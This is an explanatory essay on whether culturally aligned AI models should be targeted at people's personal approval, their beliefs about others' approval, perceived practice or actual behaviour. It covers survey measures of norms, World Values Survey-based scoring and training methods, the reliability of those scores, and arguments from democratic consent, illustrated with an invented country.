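# Should culturally aligned AI follow what people approve of or what they believe others do?

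## Four things a survey can measure about a norm

Cultural alignment means adjusting or evaluating an AI language model so that its answers fit the values or norms of a given population. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it is acceptable for a married woman in her country to take a job. She is asking about her own society, so a general opinion on women's work would not answer her question. The assistant could base its answer on whether most people there approve of married women working, whether people believe, rightly or wrongly, that their neighbours approve, whether people think working wives are common, or whether working wives really are common. These four things may differ.

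To align a model, a developer needs a target, which is the human data they train the model's answers towards or score them against. Developers often use opinion surveys such as the World Values Survey, a repeated cross-national survey of values and attitudes. They first train a base model only to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing. Given a user's question, a base model continues it the way such text tends to continue, perhaps with a reply from an internet forum or three more questions of the same sort. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. This matters for culture because a base model's output reflects what people have written, while a post-trained model's output also reflects what raters liked and what the developer wanted. A developer can use survey data in post-training or only to score a finished model.

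### The four measures

Personal approval is what a person says they find right or acceptable. Perceived approval is what a person believes others approve of. Perceived practice is what a person believes others do. Actual behaviour is what people do, as shown by observation or records.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has done much to separate these. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, drew up a survey question for each, with child marriage as their case. They would ask parents at what age their own daughters married, and whether it is good that some girls marry before 18. Then they would ask how many out of 100 older men in the community think it good, and how many out of 100 young married women there had in fact married before 18. The same pattern fits married women's work:

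| Measure | Sample question | What the answers give |
|---|---|---|
| Personal approval | Is it acceptable for a married woman to have a paid job? | The share of people who approve |
| Perceived approval | Out of 100 adults in this country, how many think it is acceptable for a married woman to have a paid job? | The average guess at the share who approve |
| Perceived practice | Out of 100 married women in this country, how many have a paid job? | The average guess at the share who work |
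| Actual behaviour | (To married women) Did you do any paid work last week? | The share who work, by their own report |

*Social Norms and Female Labor Force Participation in Egypt* (Zeitoun, El Assiouty and colleagues, 2023) covered all four measures in a telephone survey of 6,633 people for the World Bank. The survey had two versions with separate samples. One asked in detail about respondents' own beliefs and the other about what they thought their community believed, partly to keep people from adjusting their own answers to match the community's. ALIGN's *Specific instruments to measure social norms*, a guide from a research platform on gender norms, reproduces a sequence of questions from another project. The questions are whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, whether people in the village think so, whether the community would oppose a respondent who disagreed, and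 whether the respondent would encourage a sister to work after marriage if the community did not object. The last question helps show how far other people's supposed disapproval is holding the respondent back.

Small differences in wording change what the numbers mean. *Understanding How Gender Norms in MNA Impact Female Employment Outcomes* (Felicio, Gauri and colleagues, 2018), a World Bank study of Jordan, asked respondents how many women out of ten where they live fit a given description. The Egyptian survey instead reports the share of respondents who think that all or most people around them do something. If every respondent guessed that 55% of women work, the Jordanian format would give 55% and the Egyptian one 100%. Only the Jordanian figure can be compared with the true share of women who work, because it is a guess at that share.

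Survey answers also depend on who "others" are. Bicchieri and colleagues point out that a father deciding about his daughter's marriage cares what his reference network thinks, not what people in distant cities think. That network includes other families in the village, the elders, religious leaders and perhaps some relatives further away. A question about "people in this country" may therefore get an honest answer about people whose opinions don't affect his decision.

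Each measure is also prone to its own errors. People asked for their personal view may give the respectable answer, and it is hard to know beforehand which answer that is. Some will say what their neighbours want to hear, others what a visiting aid organisation wants to hear. If respondents repeat the community's supposed view as their own, researchers can't distinguish personal from perceived approval in the data. One remedy is the randomised response technique, in which each respondent secretly tosses a coin, always says "yes" on tails, and answers truthfully on heads. Only the half or so who toss heads can answer "no", so if 30% of all answers are "no", the true share is about 60%.

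Questions about other people seem safer because respondents don't have to admit anything about themselves. But respondents also have little reason to think hard about their answers, and may project their own opinions onto everyone else. Some researchers pay respondents for correct guesses, though others have found that payment makes little difference.

A laboratory game that Bicchieri and colleagues describe yields all four measures for a single act. A proposer chooses how to split $10 with a responder. The options are an equal split, $8 to $2 in the proposer's favour, or a coin flip between the two. If the responder rejects the result, neither gets anything. Among responders, 52% called the coin flip fair, while proposers guessed on average that 79% would. Among proposers, 44% chose the coin flip, while responders guessed 28%. The players therefore overestimated how many people approved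 of the coin flip and underestimated how many used it, even though each guess could earn them a dollar.

### Descriptive and injunctive norms

Social psychologists usually distinguish descriptive norms, meaning what most others do, from injunctive norms, meaning what most others approve or disapprove of (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*). Descriptive norms influence people because something everyone does is probably sensible, while injunctive norms influence them because others may disapprove if they don't comply. People confuse the two because what a society approves of is often also what its members do.

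To separate the effect of what people do from the effect of what they approve of, the researchers covered the floor of a hospital car park with handbills, wrappers, cigarette ends and cups on some occasions and cleaned it on others. Returning drivers found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin in sight. Of the 139 drivers in the analysis, 41% of those in the littered car park threw the handbill on the ground, against 11% in the clean one. Some drivers had just watched a stranger, who was working for the experimenters, drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. Among these drivers, 54% littered in the littered car park and 6% in the clean one, compared with 32% and 14% among the other drivers. The increase in the gap was statistically reliable, but the rise from 32% to 54% and the fall from 14% to 6% were not reliable individually. The litter changed the evidence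 about what other people do, but presumably not how much the drivers disapproved of littering.

In these definitions, "what most others approve of" could be a fact about the others or a belief about them, and the 1990 paper does not specify which. Later writers tend to treat it as a belief. Goldstein (2024), in *Breadwinners and caregivers*, a study of gender norms across 111 countries, defines injunctive norms as beliefs about what others approve of, and descriptive norms as beliefs about what others do. That is surely the better reading if norms are to explain conduct, since a driver can only respond to what he thinks other drivers do.

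Bicchieri calls perceived practice, a belief about what others do, an "empirical expectation". She calls perceived approval, a belief about what others think one ought to do, a "normative expectation", and personal approval a "personal normative belief". ALIGN's *Quantitative measurement of gendered social norms* equates empirical expectations with descriptive norms and normative expectations with injunctive norms. That is fine for most purposes, but Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for a practice that people keep up solely because they expect others to keep it up, such as driving on the right. "Perceived practice" and "actual behaviour" are clumsier terms but harder to confuse with each other.

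Her full definition of a social norm is worth having. According to Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

- They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of a certain kind.
- They prefer to follow the rule in those situations, provided they believe both that enough other people follow it and that enough other people expect them to follow it. For some members there is a further proviso, that those others may punish or reward them.

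The population *follows* the norm when enough of these people think the provisos hold. The definition does not fix how many is enough, and the number can differ from person to person.

The definition includes neither personal approval nor actual behaviour, so a norm can exist even if most people dislike it or nobody follows it. *The Rules We Live By* gives the example of a culture where many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, but officials take bribes anyway and everyone tolerates it. Knowing that someone condemns bribery does little to predict whether they will pay a bribe. In a later essay, *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) imagines the last human being on an empty earth. A broken chair would still be there, but the norms would be gone because they consisted of what people believed about one another.

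So an average of personal approval does not measure an injunctive norm. If a survey asks a thousand people whether they approve of married women working, the mean describes their own opinions. The injunctive norm is what they believe others approve of, which the survey would have to ask about separately. Chiu, Gelfand and colleagues (2010), in *Intersubjective Culture*, treat the mean of what people endorse and the mean of what they think their compatriots endorse as two different ways to measure a culture. The two can disagree even about whether a country is individualist. Gorur et al. (2023), in *An improved measure for the strength of social gender norms*, allow that one could call a group's average preference a "community norm", but hold that it would still differ from the norm that members perceive.

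When people know their neighbours' views, the average personal belief can sometimes stand in for the average normative expectation. In the Egyptian survey, Zeitoun and colleagues found the two close together on most questions about women's work, but they had to ask about both to find this out.

### An invented country

It helps to have some numbers to hold on to. The following country is invented, and so are its figures.

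| | True share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve of married women working | 80% | 45% |
| Married women who work | 30% | 20% |

If the user from the beginning lived in this country, an assistant that follows personal approval would tell her that most people find it acceptable for a married woman to take a job. One that follows perceived approval would tell her that opinion leans slightly against it. One that follows perceived practice would say that about one wife in five works, and one that follows actual behaviour would say that the figure is closer to one in three. Each reply matches good survey data, but the second accurately reports only what people believe others think, and is wrong about what they think themselves.

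The perception gap is the share of people who hold a view minus the share people believe hold it. In the invented country, the gap is 80 − 45 = 35 percentage points for approval and 30 − 20 = 10 points for practice. The gap can be negative, as it is for the fairness of the coin flip in the laboratory game (52 − 79 = −27 points).

The difference between 80% approval and 30% employment is larger than either gap, but it is not a perception gap, because it can exist without anyone being mistaken. A woman can approve of wives working but prefer not to work herself, want a job but not find one, or have no one to look after her children. The two percentages also cover different groups, all adults for approval and only married women for employment.

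Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others accept it. In one standard example, from Lütz and Wardil's *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2024), students who are lost after a hard lecture ask no questions because each assumes the others understood. Another is a 1972 study, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would.

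The averages suggest pluralistic ignorance in the invented country about the norm that wives should stay at home, but they don't establish it. Suppose the 80% who approve all guess that 55% approve, and the 20% who disapprove all guess 5%. The average guess is then 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 5 = 45%, as in the table, even though everyone who approves correctly believes that a majority does. To establish pluralistic ignorance, a researcher has to look at the approvers' guesses separately. We therefore add to the example that most people who approve guess that fewer than half of the population does.

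With that added, the mistake can sustain itself. *The Rules We Live By* explains that when people comply in public and keep their doubts private, each can mistake the others' compliance for conviction. In the invented country, a woman would like a job and her husband has no objection, but she sees few wives at work. She concludes that the neighbours disapprove and stays at home, which gives the woman next door one more reason to draw the same conclusion.

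## What the surveys used to align models ask

In the invented country, researchers had measured what people approved of, what they did, and what they thought others approved of and did. Surveys that span many real countries seldom measure all four. The World Values Survey (WVS), the one AI researchers use most, has many questions about what people approve of, a few about what they think others do, and none about what they think others approve of.

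### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey's national teams start from an English master questionnaire and mostly interview people face to face, according to the survey's description of its data. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Together with a sister survey in Europe, it reached more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The World Values Survey (2025) launched an eighth wave in January 2024, but AI researchers still work mainly with the seventh. They like the survey partly because its questions have fixed options, which, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, makes it easy to compare the spread of human answers with that of a model's.

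The seventh-wave questionnaire of the World Values Survey contains several kinds of question:

| What it measures | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal approval | Is "divorce", "sex before marriage" or "someone accepting a bribe in the course of their duties" justifiable? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) |
| Personal approval | "When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women" | Agree strongly to disagree strongly |
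| Personal importance | How important is family, work or religion in your life? | Very important to not at all important |
| Belief about others | Can "most people" be trusted, or do you need to be very careful? | One or the other |
| Perceived practice | How often do ordinary people in your neighbourhood have to pay a bribe to get services? | Never to always |
| Reported behaviour | How often do you attend religious services? | More than once a week to never |
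| Reported behaviour | "Signing a petition" | Have done, might do, would never do |

On the "justifiable" scale, respondents give their own judgement of 19 acts, from dodging a fare to the death penalty. Another two dozen questions measure perceived practice, meaning how common respondents think something is. These all concern corruption, elections, or neighbourhood trouble such as robbery and street fights. Interviewers don't ask how many wives have jobs or how many couples live together unmarried. The petition question is a hybrid because one of its answers, "might do", reports an intention.

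Bribery gets the fullest coverage. The WVS measures whether people condemn officials who take bribes and whether they think bribes are common, but not whether they believe their neighbours condemn bribery too. On Bicchieri's account, a norm against bribery depends on such beliefs.

On married women's work, the WVS has the question about scarce jobs and another on whether children suffer when a mother works for pay. Neither is quite what the user in the invented country asked. The survey also records each respondent's sex, marital status and employment, so a researcher could work out the share of wives with jobs. The WVS could therefore approximate the 80% who approve and the 30% who work, but not the two average guesses, 45% and 20%.

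AI researchers usually pick a subset of the questions, and their choices tend to lean further towards opinion. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) scores models on 44 questions from the opening part of the questionnaire, which covers priorities in life, qualities to encourage in children, unwelcome neighbours, and statements about work and family. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, left out questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse to answer, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life". This is sensible, since a language model has never gone to church or signed a petition, but it removes most of the questions about what people do. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, kept more of the survey, using 237 items from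 11 of its 13 parts, including those on corruption and security.

The main exception to this lean is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries according to their answers on ten survey items. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) list the items in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. Those on homosexuality and abortion use the "justifiable" scale. The others cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, national pride, an index of political priorities and an index of autonomy. A country's position on the map so combines approval with a belief about others and a report of behaviour. If a model's answers place it near Sweden, its position alone doesn't show which of these it has matched.

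### Everyday norms and etiquette

The WVS has little on manners. The Global Study of Everyday Norms covers 15 behaviours, such as singing, flirting and eating, in each of 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus or a job interview. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports that 25,422 people in 90 societies took part. Each participant rated some of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". The researchers averaged the ratings within each society and treated the average as that society's norm.

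It is unclear whether such an average measures personal or perceived approval. Participants first saw a pledge describing the survey's purpose as getting accurate measures of "your opinions", which suggests personal approval. The researchers' companion post, *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, describes people "sharing their intuitions about social appropriateness", which could mean either. A man who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus may still rate it inappropriate because he knows other passengers would disapprove. The ratings are probably best read as personal approval with an unknown amount of perceived approval mixed in. The two would differ most where people privately reject a convention that they know well.

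Smaller groups of participants rated how common each combination is, which measures perceived practice. Across the 150 combinations, commonness and appropriateness have a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But each combination received only about 377 commonness ratings worldwide, or roughly four per society, compared with about 5,560 appropriateness ratings. A developer could therefore use this study to set a country's target for appropriateness but not for perceived practice. The samples were also young (27 on average) and included many students, though their answers to questions modelled on the WVS tracked those of representative samples fairly well.

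*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) takes its answers from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas instead of a survey. The Atlas is an Australian educational resource whose editors interview members of each community and have community experts, religious leaders and academics check the entries. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn the entries into 2,633 short stories set in 75 countries. Each story comes with a question about whether a character's conduct was acceptable, and the answer is labeled yes, no or neutral. In one story set in Egypt, a dinner guest clears his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The label is "no" because the Atlas advises guests there to leave a little food as a sign of abundance.

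That label is closest to perceived approval, as informants and experts report it. It contains no percentages, so a rule that 95% of Egyptians endorse looks the same as one that 55% endorse. Crowd workers from the United States, Mexico and India agreed 84% of the time on average that the dataset's stories and labels followed from the Atlas, but this check could not show whether people in Egypt agree with the Atlas. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that no single source can represent a culture completely.

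### How an answer becomes a score

Researchers score a model on a survey question by comparing its distribution of answers with the human distribution, H, which gives the share of people who chose each option. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of models with public opinion in Asia, calculates H by counting the respondents who chose each option, weighted to make the sample resemble the population. Choenni and colleagues simplified H by merging similar answers, such as "very important" and "important", until every question had two answers.

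The model's distribution, M, gives the probability of each option in the model's answers. An early and widely reused way of getting M comes from *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), which introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *CultureBank* (2024) uses the same set-up. It asks the model how someone from a given country would respond to a question, then reads off the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next word. Other researchers ask the question many times and count the answers.

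The simplest distance between H and M is half the sum of the differences across the options:

d(H, M) = ½ × Σ |hᵢ − mᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the share of people who choose option i and mᵢ is the model's probability for it. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With two options, it equals the absolute difference between hᵢ and mᵢ for either option.

Suppose a model in the invented country answers "acceptable" 60% of the time when asked about married women having jobs. If the developer takes H from personal approval, which is 80%, the distance is |0.80 − 0.60| = 0.20. If the developer takes H from perceived approval and treats the average guess of 45% as a share, the distance is |0.45 − 0.60| = 0.15, so the same answers look better aligned.

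Suppose further training raises the share of "acceptable" answers to 70%. The distance from personal approval falls to 0.10, and the distance from perceived approval rises to 0.25. A developer who targets personal approval would report progress, while one who targets perceived approval would report a setback. For any model between 45% and 80%, the two distances add up to the perception gap of 0.35, so moving towards one target means moving away from the other.

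*CultureBank* uses a more elaborate measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JSD(H, M) = √(½ D(H‖A) + ½ D(M‖A))

A is the average of H and M. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), which measures how poorly Q predicts data that follow P. For the model at 60%, this distance is about 0.19 from personal approval and 0.13 from perceived approval, so the model is still closer to perceived approval. Researchers often subtract the distance from 1 to get a similarity score (0.81 and 0.87 here) and average that score over many questions.

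The GlobalOpinionQA prompt asks the model what someone else would answer, which sounds like a question about perceptions, but H records what people said about themselves. A model that had learned what people in the invented country mistakenly believe about each other's opinions would answer the prompt much as a local would, and would score lower as a result.

Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, tell a model that it is a citizen of a particular country and ask it the ten questions. They rescale each answer by the human mean and standard deviation, combine the ten results into two coordinates on the cultural map using weights estimated from the human data, and measure the straight-line distance to the country's own point. Because that point is an average, a model that always gives middling answers could land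 on the point of a country whose population is split evenly between the two extremes.

### How an answer becomes training data

*CultureLLM* (2024) starts with a sample of WVS questions, each paired with one answer for a given culture. It generates new wordings of each question, keeps the answer, and trains a separate model on the enlarged set for each culture, such as Arabic or Turkish. The rewording may help a model recognise the question in other forms, but it adds nothing about the culture because every variant has the same answer. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) objects more broadly that WVS answers have too little context to guide a model's behaviour in other tasks.

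Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, use rewards instead of model answers. Their method has four steps:

1. They select 62 WVS questions on which the most common answer differs between countries and which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judges relevant to themes such as gender roles and family obligations.
2. They shorten each question to a concept and sort the concepts into eight clusters. A question on whether work should always come first becomes "Work prioritization over leisure".
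3. For each country, they join the concept to the most common answer there, which gives a sentence stating what that culture holds.
4. During training, the model responds to a question and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the response with the country's sentences from the nearest cluster. A response that supports at least one sentence earns +1, one that contradicts any earns −1, and an evasive or unrelated one earns 0. Training then makes well-rewarded responses more likely.

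The third step discards the size of the majority. In the invented country, 80% approval would become a statement that married women may have jobs, and every supportive response would earn +1. A model that learned this perfectly would answer "acceptable" 100% of the time. Its distance from personal approval would be 0.20, the same as for the model that answered "acceptable" 60% of the time. In practice, Zhao and colleagues' trained models did come closer to the WVS distributions than the untrained one. If the source were perceived approval, which is 45%, the most common answer would be disapproval. The statement would then be that married women should not have jobs, and the same supportive response would earn −1.

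Zhao and colleagues call these sentences "cultural norms" and say that each represents a "normative expectation", Bicchieri's term for perceived approval. But the sentences contain the most common personal opinion, which differs from perceived approval wherever there is a perception gap. This is an easy mistake, because the WVS itself puts the "justifiable" questions under the heading "Ethical values and norms". *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* calls its 44 questions "Social Values, Norms, Stereotypes", where the master questionnaire has "attitudes" instead of "norms". A developer who reads "norm" in these papers could easily believe that the model has learned what people expect of one another.

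### Whether the scores are reliable

Like H, M is uncertain. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) used five leading models of late 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test three assumptions behind survey-based scores.

The first assumption is stability, meaning that a model's answers stay much the same when only the presentation changes. Khan and colleagues tested this on 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with data from 15 countries, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

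The other two assumptions did no better. If alignment extrapolates, a model that resembles a culture on a few issues should resemble it on the rest. But when Khan and colleagues grouped models and countries by a limited set of cultural dimensions, the groupings were close to random. If models are steerable, a prompt should get them to answer like people from a particular country, but even optimised prompts produced erratic patterns of answers unlike those of human respondents.

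These models are now two years old. Nguyen and Ahmad looked at twelve, most of them small but including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the ten cultural-map questions. For each model and question they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

A value above 1 means that the noise in a model's answer exceeds the typical difference between models. This happened for 49 of the 117 pairs that could be computed, and for GPT-4o on six questions out of ten. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but hardly moved another.

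The ratio's denominator is the spread between models, not between countries, so a question on which all models agree will get a bad ratio even if each model answers it fairly steadily. This makes the ratio a good test of whether two models can be told apart, but a weaker test of whether a model can be shown to be closer to Norway than to Nigeria. Nguyen and Ahmad did confirm the broad finding of earlier work. Under neutral prompts, all ten models they could place on the map fell in the half associated with self-expression, where Western countries cluster.

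Libovický found that the method used to get a model's answers can determine whether it appears close to a population or far from it. He measured distance as the mean squared difference between average answers. Between countries, this ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. When the small model Mistral 7B reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers repeatedly, it came within 0.022 of the United States. When he kept the reasoning prompt but took the single most likely continuation at each step, the distance was 0.188, larger than that between Germany and Iran.

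The good score of 0.022 meant that Mistral's average answer to each question was roughly right, but the model combined its answers in ways that no surveyed population did. People's answers to different questions are correlated. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society, for example, is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický computed the correlations between all pairs of questions, for people and for repeated runs of each model, and measured how far apart the two sets were. This "self-correlation distance" ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations, but was 1.62 for Mistral at its best on the simpler measure.

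Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, are more optimistic. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the distributions of answers with those of about 95,000 WVS respondents. Each model's answers varied around a stable centre, which differed from model to model and lay outside the range of any human national group. They conclude that the variation results from the model's training, the prompt and its reasoning, and is not random noise. This is compatible with much of what the critics found, because a model can have a steady lean over thousands of queries and still give a misleading result on ten questions asked once.

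The critics don't propose giving up on surveys either. Khan and colleagues want systematic robustness checks, and they want other researchers to try to overturn a result before anyone relies on it. Nguyen and Ahmad want researchers to establish that a measurement is reliable before they interpret a model's position on the map. Libovický recommends letting the model reason before it answers, drawing dozens of samples, and reporting several measures, including the self-correlation distance.

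## The case for following what people approve of

In the invented country, 80% of people think it acceptable for a married woman to take a job, but on average they guess that only 45% think so. Someone who wants AI models to follow personal approval would have the assistant go by the 80%. Respondents gave that figure by reporting their own views, which nobody knows better than they do. The 45% is their average guess about the views of strangers, most of whom they have never asked. A developer who wants to know what a population values would need a good reason to use the guesses instead.

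This first-person authority has limits. A respondent can be confused about her own values or change her mind, though her neighbour is unlikely to know them better. Her authority also doesn't extend to facts. Answers to the WVS question about whether children suffer if their mother works for pay show what people believe about children, but most respondents have no special knowledge of whether children do suffer.

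Supporters of approval can also question whether a norm has any authority over people who reject it. Suppose the assistant told the user that her neighbours expect wives to stay at home. If she asked why she should comply, it could only point to the neighbours' disapproval of wives working, yet four in five of them don't disapprove. She might still be wise to keep quiet about a job, since people who privately approve may criticise her in public, but that risk doesn't give the norm authority. The argument is weaker for conventions such as driving on the right, which people have good reason to follow whether or not they approve of them.

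According to the argument from consent, a company whose model talks to millions of people about marriage and religion has some influence over how they live, so they should have a say in what it tells them. Other people's guesses about what they would agree to don't give them that say. If everyone in the invented country had to vote in a referendum as they thought most others would, the country might well vote against letting wives work, even though four in five citizens favour letting them.

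But this argument doesn't by itself justify using attitude surveys. A man who tells the WVS that divorce is never justifiable has not agreed to anything about AI. He may want an assistant that shares his view, or one that gives no opinion and explains divorce law accurately. To find out, a developer would have to ask him how the assistant should behave.

### Who argues for it

Most people who argue from consent work on democratic input to AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, calls public input "crucial" if AI is going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that people should have a voice in choosing whose values a model follows because the choice is not purely technical, and that developers may have to keep asking because norms change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research that treats alignment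 as a governance problem, in which affected populations need a legitimate way to contribute.

CIP tried this out with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They started from Constitutional AI, a method in which a developer writes down principles and trains a model to produce responses that fit them. People can read and debate written principles, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, whereas the individual choices of paid raters are opaque. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 American adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, 275 of which survived moderation. To stop a majority from simply outvoting a minority, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns and multiplied the shares who agreed:

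consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They kept the highest-scoring statements, which in practice meant those scoring at least 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups therefore needed about 85% support in each. One with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.475 and be dropped. Even a statement with 80% support in both groups, the invented country's level of approval for working wives, would score only 0.64 and be dropped.

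Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did as well as the other model at maths and language. However, its answers to questions from US opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality.

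So a model trained on what Americans wanted from an AI moved slightly further from what Americans think. This shows that the consent argument and the attitude survey can conflict. A developer could instead ask people in the invented country which of the four replies the assistant should give the user. Their answer could more reasonably be called consent than any of the four measures.

OpenAI asked people about particular replies instead of rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts on subjects where the best answer might be a matter of opinion. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mostly on political and sexual content and on criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy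 theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred or rejected the rest, and did not ask participants about the final wording.

OpenAI and Anthropic both still consult people. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it was investing in collective alignment and similar ways of gathering feedback. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues at Anthropic wrote *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which now guides Claude, with contributions from outside reviewers and several Claude models. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks since then with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company wanted their accumulated thinking on how good character forms, rather than a public vote. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on far more people, in 159 countries, but they were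 all Claude users, and they discussed their hopes and fears for AI.

Critics say that none of this amounts to consent. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, observe that company employees write most of these documents and that no democratic process shows that the public agrees to them. The essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* sums up the answer to "who decides?" in Claude's constitution as "Anthropic decides". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control must cover a system's objectives and design as well as its feedback data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which did accept some changes to its Spec. But consulting people doesn't amount to obtaining their consent when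 the company picks both the questions and which answers to act on.

Researchers who train or score models on WVS answers seldom make these arguments. They chose the survey partly because it was convenient, and it happens to ask mainly about personal approval. Zhao and colleagues described the most common personal opinions as normative expectations, so it would be odd to count them as favoring approval over perceived approval. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, also builds a benchmark on the WVS, but she uses it to describe whose values a model expresses, not which values it ought to express. Approval data suit that purpose, which doesn't require arguing that approval is the right target.

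### Do people say what they really approve of?

First-person authority doesn't help much if respondents misreport their own views. They may do so because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described a broader habit he called preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure, among friends and colleagues as well as in interviews. One of his main examples is communist Eastern Europe, where many citizens publicly supported governments they privately disliked. Few people saw how widespread the discontent was until the protests of 1989.

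A list experiment can estimate hidden views by burying each person's answer in a count. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports how many they agree with but not which ones. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Because the division is random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often, so the difference between their average counts reflects the sensitive one:

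estimated share who agree = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

Suppose that 65% of people in the invented country tell an interviewer they approve of married women working, and that some others hide their approval because they expect people to disapprove. In a list experiment, people shown four statements agree with 2.1 on average, and people also shown a fifth statement approving of married women working agree with 2.9. The difference of 0.8 gives an estimate of 80% approval, so about 15% of the population hid their approval from the interviewer.

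The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 1 in the counts, the margin of error is nearly nine percentage points either way. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about two points, but around the wrong figure. The method also doesn't protect people who agree with all five statements, since a count of five reveals that they agree with every one.

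How much people hide depends on the subject. In *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"*, Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens (1997) used a list experiment to estimate that roughly four in ten white southerners in the United States were angry at the idea of a black family moving in next door. But in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) pooled the list experiments they could find, and the results usually differed from those of direct questions by less than ten percentage points, and on some subjects by close to zero. A bias of that size matters when opinion is evenly split, but it would not turn the invented country's 80% into a minority.

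Misreporting is also a poor reason to switch to perceived approval. People who hide their views to fit in usually report what they think others approve of, so a developer who switched for this reason would be targeting the same perceptions that distorted the reports.

Kuran has a deeper worry that list experiments can't address. When people keep their doubts to themselves, others never hear the arguments, and some come to hold the public view sincerely. A woman who has never heard anyone defend working wives may honestly disapprove of them. Those who want AI to follow approval could reply that people should hear the arguments before they answer, as members of a citizens' assembly do. That seems reasonable, but it changes the target from what people approve of to what they would approve of after discussion, which the WVS doesn't measure.

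### Approval of other people's lives

A man in the invented country who says that married women shouldn't work is expressing a preference about how other people live. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), called preferences about one's own goods and opportunities "personal" and preferences about other people's "external". He argued that a government that adds up its citizens' preferences should leave out the external ones. Suppose a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, and some people who never swim prefer the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from an admirer's. Dworkin thought this was a form of double counting, and it makes a person's share depend on how highly others regard him, so people can lose out because others despise them.

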